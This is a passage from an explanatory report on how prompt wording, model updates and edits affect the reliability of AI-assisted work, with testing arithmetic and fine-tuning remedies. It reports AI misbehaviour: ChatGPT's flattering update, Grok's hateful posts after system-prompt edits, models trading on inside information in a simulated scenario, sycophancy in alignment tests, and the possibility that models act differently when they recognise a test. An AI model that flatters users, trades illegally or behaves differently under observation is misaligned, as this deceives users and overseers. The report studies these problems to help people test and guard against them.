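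Tafreshipour and colleagues also looked at what else programmers did in the commits (sets of changes saved together) that changed a prompt. Of these commits, 59.7% added features, 18.9% fixed bugs and 14.5% reorganised code. If that is right, much of the cost of changing prompts is part of the budget for new features and would not be recorded as maintenance. But a language model assigned the categories, using an approach with a reported accuracy of 51%, so the 59.7% is rough.

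Only 204 of the 931 commit messages, or 21.9%, mentioned the prompt at all. Of those, 142 were no more informative than "Update prompts". The other 62, about 7% of all the commit messages, explained what had changed or why. Unless the change is explained elsewhere, such as in comments or discussions, a programmer who later finds an odd sentence in a prompt can't tell whether it prevents a serious error or does nothing. Deleting it could bring the error back, and testing it takes time, so poor records raise $U$.

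Some edits introduced contradictions. One prompt told the model to generate code in chunks of 400 lines and ended with "Generate the next 400 lines". A programmer changed the first number to 150 and left the second. Another prompt asked for chapters that were "not short" but also said "Keep it short!" A language model flagged 205 edits as possibly inconsistent, and the researchers confirmed 15. That is about 1% of the changed prompts, though the researchers did not check the edits that the model had not flagged. Because there were many false alarms, a company using such a checker would have to pay someone to review its warnings.

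The researchers then tried to test whether edits had the intended effect. Among 101 projects with documented prompt changes, they could run the old and new prompts in only seven, because the rest lacked suitable tests or example inputs. The replies changed as intended in four projects and did not change in two. In the seventh, the new prompt produced content nobody had asked for. Seven projects are too few to estimate how often edits fail, but the lack of suitable tests or inputs in the other 94 suggests that many teams had no easy way to check.

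### Prompt work on one mobile game

Oliveira (2026), in *Less Is More*, estimates that prompts took 30% to 40% of the AI-related effort on Palabrita, an Android word-guessing game that runs small language models on the phone. Oliveira built it alone in five days. About 90 of the project's 204 commits concerned AI, so if commits are a fair guide to effort, prompt work took roughly 13% to 18% of the whole project.

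At first the model had to generate a complete puzzle: a word, its category, its difficulty and five hints, all in a strict format. It broke the rule on word length 30% to 50% of the time. Oliveira rewrote the prompts four times, adding concrete examples and words such as "CRITICAL", which helped but did not solve the problem. By the fifth day, the game took its words from a prepared list and the model wrote three short hints. If the model failed, the game used stock hints. Much of the effort therefore went into prompts for generating complete puzzles, which the model no longer does in the finished game.

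This is a single case, and the percentage is the developer's own estimate. The models were tiny, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters in the finished game. Oliveira notes that developers can often write a prompt for a large cloud model once and leave it, so the share may be much lower in projects that use one. Oliveira tested three models and released the game with two, and each supported model needed its own prompt tuning. That probably applies to other projects too, so every extra model adds another $F$ and another series of repairs.

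### When the model changes and the prompt stays the same

A prompt found by trial and error suits the model it was tested on. An updated model calculates different scores for the same tokens, so the most likely label for the dishwasher complaint could change from "High" to "Medium" even though the shop had not changed the prompt.

An update can also change how the model handles anything the prompt doesn't specify. Suppose the employee never asked for short letters because the old model always wrote them, but the new one writes two pages. Her prompt was always underspecified, but she had no reason to notice before the update. *What Prompts Don't Say* found that underspecified prompts were about twice as likely to get worse when the model or prompt changed, with accuracy sometimes falling by more than 20%.

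Software that reads a model's output can fail even when the answer is right. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same programming problems to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of replies that ran without alteration fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Many of the replies would have run if a program had first removed the marks. The models are old, but the same failure can occur in any program that expects a reply in an exact form.

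Sometimes the request itself stops working, as it does on recent Claude Opus models if a template sets its own temperature. A new tokenizer can also push a prompt over a length limit or budget it used to fit.

OpenAI's guide to GPT-4.1 (2025) warned that prompts tuned for other models might not work immediately, because the new model followed instructions more literally and inferred fewer unstated rules. OpenAI's general prompting guide recommends tying a product to a dated version of a model, called a snapshot, and building tests to rerun whenever the prompt or the model changes.

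A snapshot lets a company choose when to pay $U$, but the company can't avoid the cost forever because providers eventually retire old versions. Staff who use a chat window usually have no such choice, and may learn of an update only when their usual prompt gives a strange answer.

Not every model update makes existing prompts work less well, and a better model may need a simpler prompt. But a company can't assume that its prompt will transfer to the new model, as with the optimised chess prompts.

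### Regression tests when outputs vary

A regression test reruns cases that worked before to check that a changed prompt or model still handles them. In ordinary software, the same input should usually give exactly the same output, so one mismatch is enough to fail the test. That rule doesn't work for a language model. Suppose the employee's template has a 95% chance of labelling each complaint correctly. If she required 100 correct labels out of 100, the template would fail more than 99% of the time even if nothing had changed.

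She needs checks that allow for harmless variation. Software can test whether a label is one of the three permitted words and whether it matches the one staff agreed on. It can check a letter for required facts, such as the repairer's visit, and for forbidden statements, such as a promise of a refund. Comparing the whole letter with an old one would flag every change in wording.

She also needs a pass mark. Suppose she accepts any result of at least 90 right out of 100. These are the chances that the template passes:

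| True accuracy after the change | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 95%, as before | 99% |
| 90% | 58% |
| 85% | 10% |

This test rarely raises a false alarm and usually catches a 10-point fall, but it misses a 5-point fall more than half the time. A higher pass mark would catch more small falls but also raise more false alarms. Including more complaints in the test would reduce both kinds of error.

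A more sensitive test is to compare the old and new versions complaint by complaint, as she would compare two wordings. If the versions were equally good, about as many labels would go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Suppose 12 went from right to wrong and three went from wrong to right. A split at least that lopsided in the same direction would happen by chance less than 2% of the time, so the new version is probably worse. She should also read the 12 complaints, because the new errors might all concern gas leaks.

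Cases that must never fail need many more runs. If the new version mislabels a gas leak 5% of the time, she has an 86% chance of missing the fault in three runs. She would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

Running 100 complaints three times costs about 58 cents in computing, at the GPT-5.6 Luna prices and token counts from the chess study. Most of $U$ is staff time for reading failures, revising the prompt and running the test again. A policy change takes more staff time than a model update because the answers marked correct in the test set may now be wrong. If the shop decides that every leak is urgent, somebody has to relabel the leaks in the test set before the test results are useful.

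A rough calculation shows how much testing is worth paying for. Let $b$ be the chance that a change breaks the prompt, $d$ the resulting rise in the error rate, $n$ the number of uses before anyone would otherwise notice, and $L$ the cost of an error. The expected loss from skipping the test is

$$b\,d\,n\,L$$

If there is a 20% chance that the error rate rises by 5 percentage points over 20,000 uses, and each wrong label costs 50 cents, the expected loss is $100. At $40 an hour, that would pay for two and a half hours of work. If each error cost $5, the expected loss would be $1,000, which would pay for 25 hours.

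Testing does not catch every problem. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. The new version had done well in automated tests and in trials with a small share of users, but OpenAI had no test specifically for flattery. As a first quick remedy, it edited the system prompt.

### When a system prompt edit goes wrong

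An edit to a system prompt reaches every user at once, including those whose own prompts have worked for months. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler. xAI blamed an update to the code that supplies Grok's instructions, not the underlying language model. The update was live for 16 hours.

xAI then ran experiments to find the lines responsible. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which is a reasonable request when the post is friendly and a dangerous one when it is hateful. A test using only ordinary posts might well have missed the problem.

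Two months earlier, someone at xAI had edited Grok's system prompt without authorisation, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI said the edit had bypassed its review process. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent staff from changing them without review and set up a team to monitor replies around the clock.

These cases are extreme, so they are weak evidence of how often an edit harms a product, but they show that the formula leaves out some consequences of a bad edit. xAI had to diagnose and repair the prompt, which is part of $U$, but it also had to apologise publicly and pay for permanent oversight. The equivalent for a small shop would be sending out letters for a week that promise refunds it doesn't give.

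### Hours spent supervising AI and hours saved

Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *The Work AI Index 2026*, give the most striking figure for the human labour behind AI: 6.4 hours a week per worker. They surveyed 6,000 full-time workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia who do most of their work on a computer. The time divides as follows:

| Activity | Hours per week |
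|---|---|
| Giving the AI context | 2.3 |
| Supervising its output | 2.2 |
| Debugging, including re-prompting, adding context and switching models | 1.7 |
| Other, such as cleaning up and moving between tools | 0.2 |

The publisher is Glean, which sells workplace AI software, and the lead authors work at its Work AI Institute. Most of the other authors are university academics. Glean has an interest in the result because its product is meant to give AI access to a company's information, and supplying context is the largest item in the table. This does not make the figures wrong, but they are workers' own estimates rather than measured times.

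The same workers said that AI automation saved them about 11 hours a week. Their net gain may not be 4.6 hours (11 minus 6.4), because some workers may already have deducted the time they spend on corrections, and others may have left out other time they lost. In *AI Isn't Breaking Work. It's Already Broken*, Newport relays Hinds's explanation that the 11 hours don't count all the time people spend waiting for AI agents.

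Other surveys report much smaller savings. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) uses a large Northeastern University survey of American adults, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) uses a government survey. Bick, Blandin and Deming estimate the share of all work hours that generative AI saves in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, a series that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes. Gallup asked about productivity instead of hours in *AI and Workplace Productivity*. Gallup is a polling company that also sells management advice, including on adopting AI.

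| Survey | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Lazer and colleagues | 20,275 US workers, summer 2026 | 33% save at least an hour a week, and 9% save eight hours or more |
| U.S. Census Bureau | US workers who had used AI in the last week, March 2026 | 25% saved less than an hour, and 31% saved one to two hours |
| Bick and colleagues | US employed adults aged 18 to 64, first quarter of 2026 | AI saved 2.2% of all work hours |
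| Gallup | Employees of organisations that have implemented AI, May 2026 | 65% see a positive effect on their productivity |

On a 40-hour week, 2.2% is about 52 minutes. That average includes people who never use AI, and the savings are so uneven that it is a poor guide to any one office. In the Northeastern survey, the 9% of workers who save eight hours or more account for over half of all the hours saved.

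The Census Bureau asked how many extra hours people would have needed to finish their work without AI, though CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* describes the figures as savings per task. A careful answer already accounts for time spent prompting and checking, because the worker is comparing the whole job done with AI to the same job done without it. Subtracting Glean's 6.4 hours from such an answer would count that time twice.

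The 6.4 hours can't describe the average employee either. Hinds and colleagues say that workers spend 37% of their time with AI supervising and correcting it, which implies about 17 hours with AI per week. According to the FRED Blog, also from the St. Louis Fed, generative AI now assists with 6.3% of work hours, or two and a half hours in a 40-hour week. Part of the gap arises because Glean's survey covered only computer-based workers and, as its authors acknowledge, overrepresents technology companies, senior staff and AI users. But the gap is so wide that differences in the questions, or in how people estimate their time, probably matter too.

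Hinds and colleagues count checking high-stakes output as a productive part of the 6.4 hours. Workers who reported gains in both productivity and quality spent 40% of their AI time on supervision and correction, compared with 33% for those who reported the least benefit. In the Gallup report *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, Kemp (2026) found that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, while most notice no change in mental effort. That would fit a shift from writing to checking, although the survey can't confirm it.

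None of these surveys gives a separate figure for prompting. The closest is the 1.7 hours of debugging in Glean's survey, about a quarter of the 6.4 hours, but debugging there includes changing models and adding information as well as re-prompting. Adding the 2.3 hours of supplying context gives four hours of prompt work in the broadest sense, though much of that time is spent providing facts the model needs however the request is worded. Hinds and colleagues also report that 60% of workers rerun the same prompt in several tools because the first output wasn't good enough, hoping for a better model or a better output by chance. An employer who used the 6.4 hours to estimate the savings from a shared prompt library would therefore expect far too much, since staff with a good template still have to supply the facts of each case and check the result.

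## How sensitivity to wording affects the reliability of AI-assisted work

Sending the same prompt to an AI tool again measures only run-to-run variation. A model can have almost none of that and still be very sensitive to wording. People often trust an answer because it came back the same when they asked again, but this doesn't test whether rewording the prompt would change the answer.

### The same answer every time

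Suppose the employee's template labels the dishwasher complaint "High" with a probability of 0.98, and her colleague's equivalent template labels it "Medium" with a probability of 0.98. If they each run their own template ten times, each has an 82% chance of getting the same label every time. Both will probably feel certain, and at least one of them will be wrong. Running the templates more times would make them more confident but wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

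A larger sample can make a reported average more misleading when all the results come from one wording, because the estimate becomes more precise only for that wording. Suppose equivalent wordings label 35% of complaints as urgent on average, but an employee's wording labels only 30%. With 100 complaints, her 95% confidence interval would run from about 21% to 39%, which includes 35%. With 2,000, it would run from about 28% to 32%, which excludes it.

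Messing found this effect in data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies. Three judge models scored 4,676 pairs of replies, each using five prompts. Intervals based on one judge and one prompt were reasonably accurate for samples of 100 pairs, but for samples of 2,000, only 78% of the 95% intervals contained the average over all judges and prompts.

A model can give the same answer every time a prompt is repeated and still change its answer when the prompt changes. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put ten questions from international values surveys to 12 models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same answer in all ten repeats of each question, but across 30 versions of the system prompt, its answers on whether homosexuality is justifiable had a standard deviation of 1.23 points on a ten-point scale. The versions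 differed in tone (neutral, friendly or combative) and in whether they told the model to answer as, for example, an average person or a world citizen. Some of those descriptions could reasonably call for different answers, so not all of the variation is prompt sensitivity in the strict sense. Changing the tone alone moved Mistral 7B's position on a map of national values by 2.4 units, comparable to the distance between some countries.

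### Choosing genes for follow-up

In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) tested for this kind of failure on a cancer research task. Biologists often compare how active each gene is in two kinds of tissue, in this case lung tumours and lymph nodes. For each gene, statistical software calculates an effect size, which is how much its activity differs, and an adjusted p-value, which is lower when the evidence for a difference is stronger. In this data set, 127 genes had borderline p-values. Riasat asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 to pick the 20 genes most likely to be real findings.

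One prompt told the models to use both effect size and statistical evidence. The other told them to rank mainly by effect size and to use the p-value only to break ties. Each model received the same table ten times per prompt, at a temperature of zero. Repeats of one prompt gave nearly identical lists, but the lists from the two prompts could be very different:

| Model | Genes on both lists | Jaccard index |
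|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 of 20 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3 | 3 of 20 | 0.08 |

The Jaccard index is the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on at least one of them. For GPT-5.2, the index is 17/23.

The two prompts use different ranking rules, so they are not strictly equivalent. Riasat says they have the same meaning but concedes that the difference in emphasis may have shifted the task. A model that followed each prompt should probably return somewhat different lists, so Gemini's new list could be correct under the new rule.

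Another of Riasat's prompts suggests why Gemini's list changed so much. It was almost identical to the prompt that asked for both criteria. Gemini returned exactly the 20 genes with the lowest p-values, while GPT-5.2's list included only five of those. Gemini had apparently ranked genes by p-value alone, so its list had to change almost completely once effect size became the main criterion. GPT-5.2 had probably given effect size more weight from the start. The prompt was underspecified because it didn't state how to balance the two criteria, and each model weighted them differently. A biologist who repeated the prompt ten times would get the same weighting each time and see no sign that other weightings were possible.

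Claude's perfect overlap does not show that it is reliable. On the nearly identical prompt, its list included none of the 20 genes with the lowest p-values. In another ranking task, it returned 20 gene names per run that were not in the table.

Software can easily catch some of these errors, such as a name on a list that doesn't appear in the table. One task was only to list the 35 genes with adjusted p-values between 0.05 and 0.10. Gemini's scores on that task are consistent with a list of nearly all 127 borderline genes, a mistake that a spreadsheet filter would reveal in seconds. The top-20 ranking is harder to check because there is no agreed right answer. Laboratory experiments would eventually show which genes were false leads, but the team would have to pay for them first. If the biologist can write down how to weigh the two criteria, ordinary software can do the ranking exactly.

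### Medical advice

Patients can describe the same symptoms in many ways, and the advice they get should not depend on the wording. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) used 100 questions from MedMCQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions from medical education. One version of each question replaced medical terms with synonyms, such as "pyrexia" for "fever", and another rearranged the sentences.

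The models are old: GPT-3.5, Llama 3, a medical version of Llama 3, and two medical models from years before ChatGPT, ClinicalBERT and BioBERT. Their "response rate" was 98% to 99% on the original questions, about 96% with synonyms, and 93% to 95% with rearranged sentences.

It is unclear what these percentages measure. Alkaeed defines the response rate as the share of valid responses, which need not be correct, but counts a wrong diagnosis as a failure in a worked example and treats similar figures as accuracy in the conclusion. Some of the synonyms also changed the meaning, such as when "auscultation" (listening to sounds inside the body) became "stethoscope". The study is therefore little help in estimating how often a current model's medical advice would change with the wording.

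The worked example shows how different two errors can look to a user. The model has to diagnose a 72-year-old smoker with a productive cough, wheezing and a barrel chest, and reply in a fixed data format. The right answer is chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. When the prompt was reworded with synonyms, the model gave the right diagnosis but put it under the wrong field name, which a program reading the reply would reject at once. When the prompt's sentences were rearranged, the model again used the wrong field name, but it also diagnosed pulmonary oedema, or fluid in the lungs. Correcting the field name would fix the first reply, but the second would still contain a wrong diagnosis that looked like a right answer.

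*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) has a better check on whether the rewording changed the case. It compared models' and physicians' judgments of whether a patient could manage at home, should see a clinician, or needed a test or referral. One analysis kept only the cases in which most physicians recommended the same thing before and after the rewrite. On these, the physicians' performance changed by 0.8 percentage points on average, while the models' fell substantially. This is good evidence that the models reacted to details that should not have affected the recommendation, but weaker evidence that physicians are steadier than models, because the analysis selected cases on which most physicians had been steady.

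Earlier results vary too much to give a typical size for the effect of wording on performance. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) cites work on clinical models in which phrasing changed performance by 8% to 50%, and the order of the information changed it by 5% to 18%.

A clinician who has examined the smoker would probably question a diagnosis of pulmonary oedema, especially if she had formed her own view before reading the model's. A patient at home has no clinician to check the model's advice, and asking again in the same words will often produce the same answer. If the model sends someone to a doctor unnecessarily, the doctor can correct the mistake, but if it wrongly tells someone to stay at home, nobody may look at the case again until the patient gets worse.

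### Labelling text for research

Social scientists use language models to label thousands of texts and then test hypotheses on the labels. They might ask whether Conservative manifestos in the UK contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. Even a few wrong labels can change the answer if most are in one party's manifestos.

In Messing's analyses of safety ratings and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than standard errors that included uncertainty from the choice of prompt, judge and settings. Suppose a researcher finds a 5-point difference between two parties, with a standard error of 2 points. The difference is 2.5 standard errors, which is statistically significant. If the standard error is too small by the same proportion, the correct one is between 4.3 and 6.7 points. The difference is then only about one standard error and could easily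 be due to chance.

The choice of judge affected the safety ratings far more than wording did, but 12.4% of the variance came from wording affecting some judges' ratings more than others'. A researcher who finds that wording makes no difference with one model can't assume the same of another.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often the choice of model and prompt leads to a wrong conclusion. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and five to seven prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses twice, once with the models' labels and once with human labels. Averaged over the prompts, GPT-4o's labels gave a significant difference in 26% of cases where the human labels showed none, and missed 32% of the differences that the human labels did show. GPT-4o was one of the best models in the test, though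 newer models may do better.

No style of prompt reliably prevented errors. In Baumann and colleagues' analysis, whether a prompt contained examples and how detailed it was accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in errors. A paraphrase can still change an individual result, however. Errors were most common when the p-value was close to 0.05, where a few labels can decide the outcome.

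A researcher is unlikely to notice the problem by reading a sample of the labels. In one task, labels with an F1 score of 96% still led to a wrong conclusion 16% of the time. Human labels offer better protection. When Baumann and colleagues drew conclusions from 100 human labels and no model labels, the false positive rate was only around 10%. But a sample that small misses many real differences.

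### Trying prompts until a result appears

An analyst can also get a false result by trying several prompts and reporting the one that gives the answer she wants. *Prompt-Hacking* (2025) calls this "PARKing", short for Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes. It works like selection error, except that the analyst is choosing a conclusion instead of a score. She may do this without intending to cheat. If she expects a difference between the parties and a prompt doesn't produce one, the prompt looks bad to her, and she rewrites it.

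A researcher who tries several prompts is more likely to find a difference that doesn't exist. If each prompt has an independent 5% chance of a false positive, ten prompts give a 40% chance of at least one. At GPT-4o's false positive rate of 26%, five prompts would give a 78% chance. The real chances are lower because prompts applied to the same texts tend to make the same mistakes.

For 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, Baumann and colleagues found at least one combination of model and prompt that produced a false one. The figure was 69.7% with only the seven best models. For 68.3% of the hypotheses where the human labels did show a difference, some combination reversed its direction. An analyst who changed only the wording would have fewer combinations to choose from, so these figures overstate what rewording alone can do.

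Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, tested newer models, up to Claude Opus 4.8, on two tasks where there was nothing to find. One task was to spot AI-written text among 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. They used 11 setups that varied the prompt, the sampling settings and the number of reviews per prompt.

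Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled none of the reviews as AI-written in the eight setups that showed it one review at a time, but 11% to 13% of them in the three setups that showed it ten at a time. An analyst who used only the larger batches could have repeated the test under different settings and found a steady 11% to 13%. The reviews are too old to be AI-written, so that result is wrong. If they were from 2026, nobody could tell that it was wrong. The five newest models labelled at most 2% of the reviews as AI-written in any setup.

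In the other task, models decided which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories. There was no diet or other intervention between the days, so the later day should have come out lower about half the time. Thomas and colleagues counted a false result if a model chose the later day in at least 53 of 100 pairs, a lenient threshold that coin flips would reach 31% of the time. Only two combinations of model and setup reached 59, the number needed for statistical significance. Trying different prompts on this task would therefore rarely have produced a statistically significant false result.

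Readers of the analyst's paper would see one prompt and one result. If they ran the same prompt on the same model, they would probably get the same result, so replicating it would not expose the problem. Thomas and colleagues suggest that researchers publish their full plan in advance and then run it on the next suitable model to come out. For the models they tested, the average wait would have been about two weeks. The false result disappeared on the next model in 17 of 23 cases with the peer reviews and 32 of 44 (73%) with the food diaries. The diary figure is close to what chance would produce, because coin flips that reached 53% once would fall short the next time in 69% of cases.

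Companies can also inflate their leaderboard scores by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Messing estimates what a company could gain by submitting 27 versions to Chatbot Arena, the number Meta reportedly tested privately before launching Llama 4. With a typical number of human votes per model, the best version's rating would be about 10 points too high. If a single judge model and a single prompt replaced the voters, the excess would be 41 points. More votes reduce the random error in human ratings, but they don't remove the error from relying on one judge model and one prompt.

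### Yes-or-no decisions

Some software needs only a yes-or-no answer, such as whether an application complies with a policy. In *Measuring LLMs’ Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) asked five models 200 opinion questions on subjects such as education and public policy, with five paraphrases of each question. The models ran at temperature zero and could answer only "Yes", "No" or "Neither".

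Alhetelah and Ahmad tested five models that are now old. For each question, they calculated the share of paraphrases that got the model's most common answer. This share averaged about 90% or 91% for DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and was lower for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

Even with a consistency of 90%, wording can change the answers to many questions. If each affected question had one different answer out of five, half of the questions would be affected. Even if the disagreements were as concentrated as possible, with two yes, two no and one neither, wording would change the answer to one question in six.

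A model can also look consistent because it gives the same answer to almost everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement between the answers to the original questions and to their paraphrases, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose a model answers "Yes" 90% of the time and "No" otherwise. Two unrelated answers would agree 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of the time. If the model's answers to originals and paraphrases agree 88% of the time, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.06/0.18, or only 0.33. In the study, kappa was between 0.64 and 0.67 for the three most consistent models and 0.31 for the other two. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B also gave the same answer as each other 93% of the time, as one would expect if both nearly always answered "Yes".

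Some of the changed answers may have been reasonable. One question was whether higher education should be free for students, and one paraphrase was whether it would be fair to make university accessible "without financial burden". Someone who supports cheap loans could answer the two differently. Only one author checked the paraphrases. The choice of model also affected the answers far more than the wording did, since Claude's answers matched those of each other model on only 33% to 48% of the prompts.

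These results are only a rough guide to screening, because opinion questions have no right answer, while a policy screen should have written criteria that leave less room for the wording to matter. But a screening error would be hard to notice, since an applicant who gets a "No" sees neither the prompt nor the answer that another wording would have produced. If the office uses one template for everyone, its decisions will look consistent, but the same kinds of applicant may lose out every time. If staff write their own prompts, two identical applications can get different answers.

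A human check helps most if the reviewer sees rejected applications as well as accepted ones, because otherwise the office won't find the people it wrongly turned away. Asking the model for the rule and the passage behind each decision lets the reviewer check them against the application, though a model can also write a plausible reason for a wrong answer.

### Conduct in simulated scenarios

Changes in wording can also affect whether a model breaks a rule. In one simulated scenario, the model trades shares for a company in financial trouble and receives a tip about a secret merger. The message warns that management would be unhappy if anyone discovered the company had used inside information. Researchers ran seven models from 2024 and 2025 through the original scenario and 36 altered versions, 300 times each. The alterations included new names, different punctuation and complete rewrites.

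Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B refused to trade on the tip. DeepSeek V3.1, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3 235B often traded on it. Three of these four had no violations under one version and violation rates between 70% and 88% under another.

Changing the company's name was enough to change Llama's behaviour. It traded illegally in 43% of runs when the company was called Meridian Partners and in 88% when it was called Phoenix Asset Management. With 300 runs per name, chance cannot explain the difference. The complete rewrites test the effect of wording less cleanly because some also changed small facts, such as whether the stock had lost 7% or 8%, though none of those facts affects whether the trade is legal.

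If a model commits no violations in 300 runs of one version of a prompt, a tester can be 95% confident that its true violation rate for that version is below about 1%. This limit doesn't apply to other versions.

A smaller study from mid-2026 examined which kinds of rewording most affect alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The researchers applied 26 variations, from typos to changes of tone, to a handful of prompts that tested honesty, attempts to persuade, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Fourteen models answered each original prompt 20 times and each variation four times.

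In the sycophancy test, the variations changed nearly every model's score more than repeating the original prompt did. The evidence was weaker in the other two tests. The only variation with a consistent effect was presenting the request as hypothetical, which made models more sycophantic, mainly the less capable ones. The results did not show that changes of tone mattered more than typos or that more capable models were steadier, though the researchers had expected both.

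That finding needs a larger test. There were only seven original prompts, and with 26 variations and three evaluations, a few combinations would stand out by chance. A hypothetical question may also be a different request from a real one.

Neither study shows how often models misbehave in ordinary use. The insider-trading scenario puts unusual pressure on the model, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. A real trading agent would also have its own system prompt and should have restrictions on what it can buy. The four models that broke the law did so more often in the original scenario, which comes from a well-known paper, than on average across the altered versions. They may have learned from the published text, or its wording may contain some cue that encourages the trade.

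Sensitivity to wording matters for deployed systems because users will phrase requests in far more ways than any test includes. A company that approves a model after testing only one wording of a scenario has little evidence about how the model will behave with other wordings.

A manager who looked only at the results of an insider trade would see a profit and have no reason to investigate. She could find the problem if she had a log of the messages the model received, and she could prevent the trade by requiring approval before any order goes through. Sycophancy is harder to catch because a user whose business plan gets high praise has little reason to ask for a second opinion, and if she asks the same question again, she will probably get more praise.

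## Ways to make results depend less on exact wording

A company that trains its own model can make it less sensitive to wording. People who only use a model can combine the answers to several wordings, use a tool that fills in what a prompt leaves out, or test each revision on a growing set of cases. These remedies address different causes, so the wrong one can use a lot of resources with little effect.

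### Training on varied wordings

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of the work it should do. If every example uses the same template, the model may come to depend on it. The simplest remedy is to put each example into several templates and train on all the versions.

Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, compared ways of training on multiple prompt templates, using two small models with up to about a billion parameters and two with 8 billion. They trained the models on 48 datasets, tested them on 11 others with new kinds of task, and scored each reply from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the right answer. For the small models, the best method used one template per batch of training examples and switched templates between batches. With this method, Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.36 under its worst template, compared with 0.21 after training on a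 single template per dataset. Qwen3 0.6B scored 0.45, compared with 0.31. Several of the multi-template methods lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score under its worst template.

Two more elaborate methods rarely did better. PPCL penalises a model when equivalent prompts lead to different probabilities for the answer. It made the Llama models' probabilities more consistent on familiar tasks but not on new ones. CoIN trains a model to give equivalent prompts similar hidden states. It made these states more alike when the right answer followed the prompt, but the effect almost vanished at the end of the prompt itself, where the model has to start answering.

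Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, tries to improve the training step. At each step, the software calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to make to each parameter. Different templates for the same question can call for opposite changes. In Llama 3.2 1B, at least two of the five templates conflicted on 57% of the parameters. Random directions would conflict on 94%, so the templates mostly agreed. Averaging the gradients still shrank the overall change by about a fifth.

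Sadrieh's method Prompt-TIES resolves the conflicts as follows:

1. Calculate a separate gradient for each template.
2. Set the smallest 20% of the values in each gradient to zero.
3. For each parameter, add up the remaining values and note whether the total is positive or negative.
4. Average only the values with the same sign as the total.

Suppose three templates give changes of +0.6, +0.4 and −0.4 for one parameter. The ordinary average is +0.2, but Prompt-TIES leaves out the −0.4 and averages the other two to get +0.5. A variant, Prompt-DARE, zeroes a random 20% of the values in step 2 and scales up the rest to compensate.

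To test the methods, Sadrieh measured how much the score on a single question varied between templates. The measure excludes questions that a model failed under every template, since constant failure would look like stability. Both methods roughly halved this variance on the two small models. Llama 3.2 1B became somewhat less accurate, while Qwen3 0.6B had its highest accuracy with these methods.

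More consistent answers were not always right. Sadrieh looked at six questions on which a model trained on randomly mixed templates was especially unstable. With Prompt-TIES, the model answered four of them the same way under every template, but at least one of those answers was wrong.

The advantage disappeared on the 8B models. Sadrieh trained these with LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources because it adjusts a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, and suspects that LoRA gradients need aligning before merging. The larger models differed in both size and training technique, so either could be the reason.

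Substantial sensitivity remained after every kind of training, with a gap between the best and worst templates of 34% to 57% of the average score, depending on the model. These were small models with no earlier training in following instructions, so current commercial models are probably much less sensitive. Overlap scoring also penalises right answers in an unexpected form, and the gap shrank when the models only had to rank given options.

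Each multi-template run took six to ten hours, on one graphics processor for a small model and four for an 8B model. If a processor costs $3 an hour to rent, a ten-hour run on four processors costs $120. Someone also has to write the templates, and Prompt-TIES needs memory for one gradient per template. The company pays for training once, however many prompts its staff send, until it replaces the underlying model and has to train again.

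### Combining the answers to several wordings

The employee can't retrain a commercial model, but she could write five versions of her complaint template, run every complaint through all five and keep the most common label. At the GPT-5.6 Luna prices and token counts from the chess study, one call costs $0.0019 and five cost $0.0096. The four extra calls would add about $3 a week for 400 complaints a week, or $7,700 a day for a company with a million requests a day. Software can send all five calls at once, so the wait is as long as the slowest reply.

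If a wrong label costs 50 cents to fix, voting pays for itself once it raises accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. If the model gives only a label, with no reasoning, the calls cost so little that a gain of 0.1 points is enough.

Suppose each wording gives the right label with probability $p$, and the wordings make their errors independently. The chance that at least three of the five are right is

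$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}p^k(1-p)^{5-k}$$

When $p$ is 0.8, this comes to 94%. But equivalent wordings often fail on the same items. A vote would leave the Fixed model from the earlier example at 80% but would raise the Rotating model, which fails on different items under each wording, to 100%.

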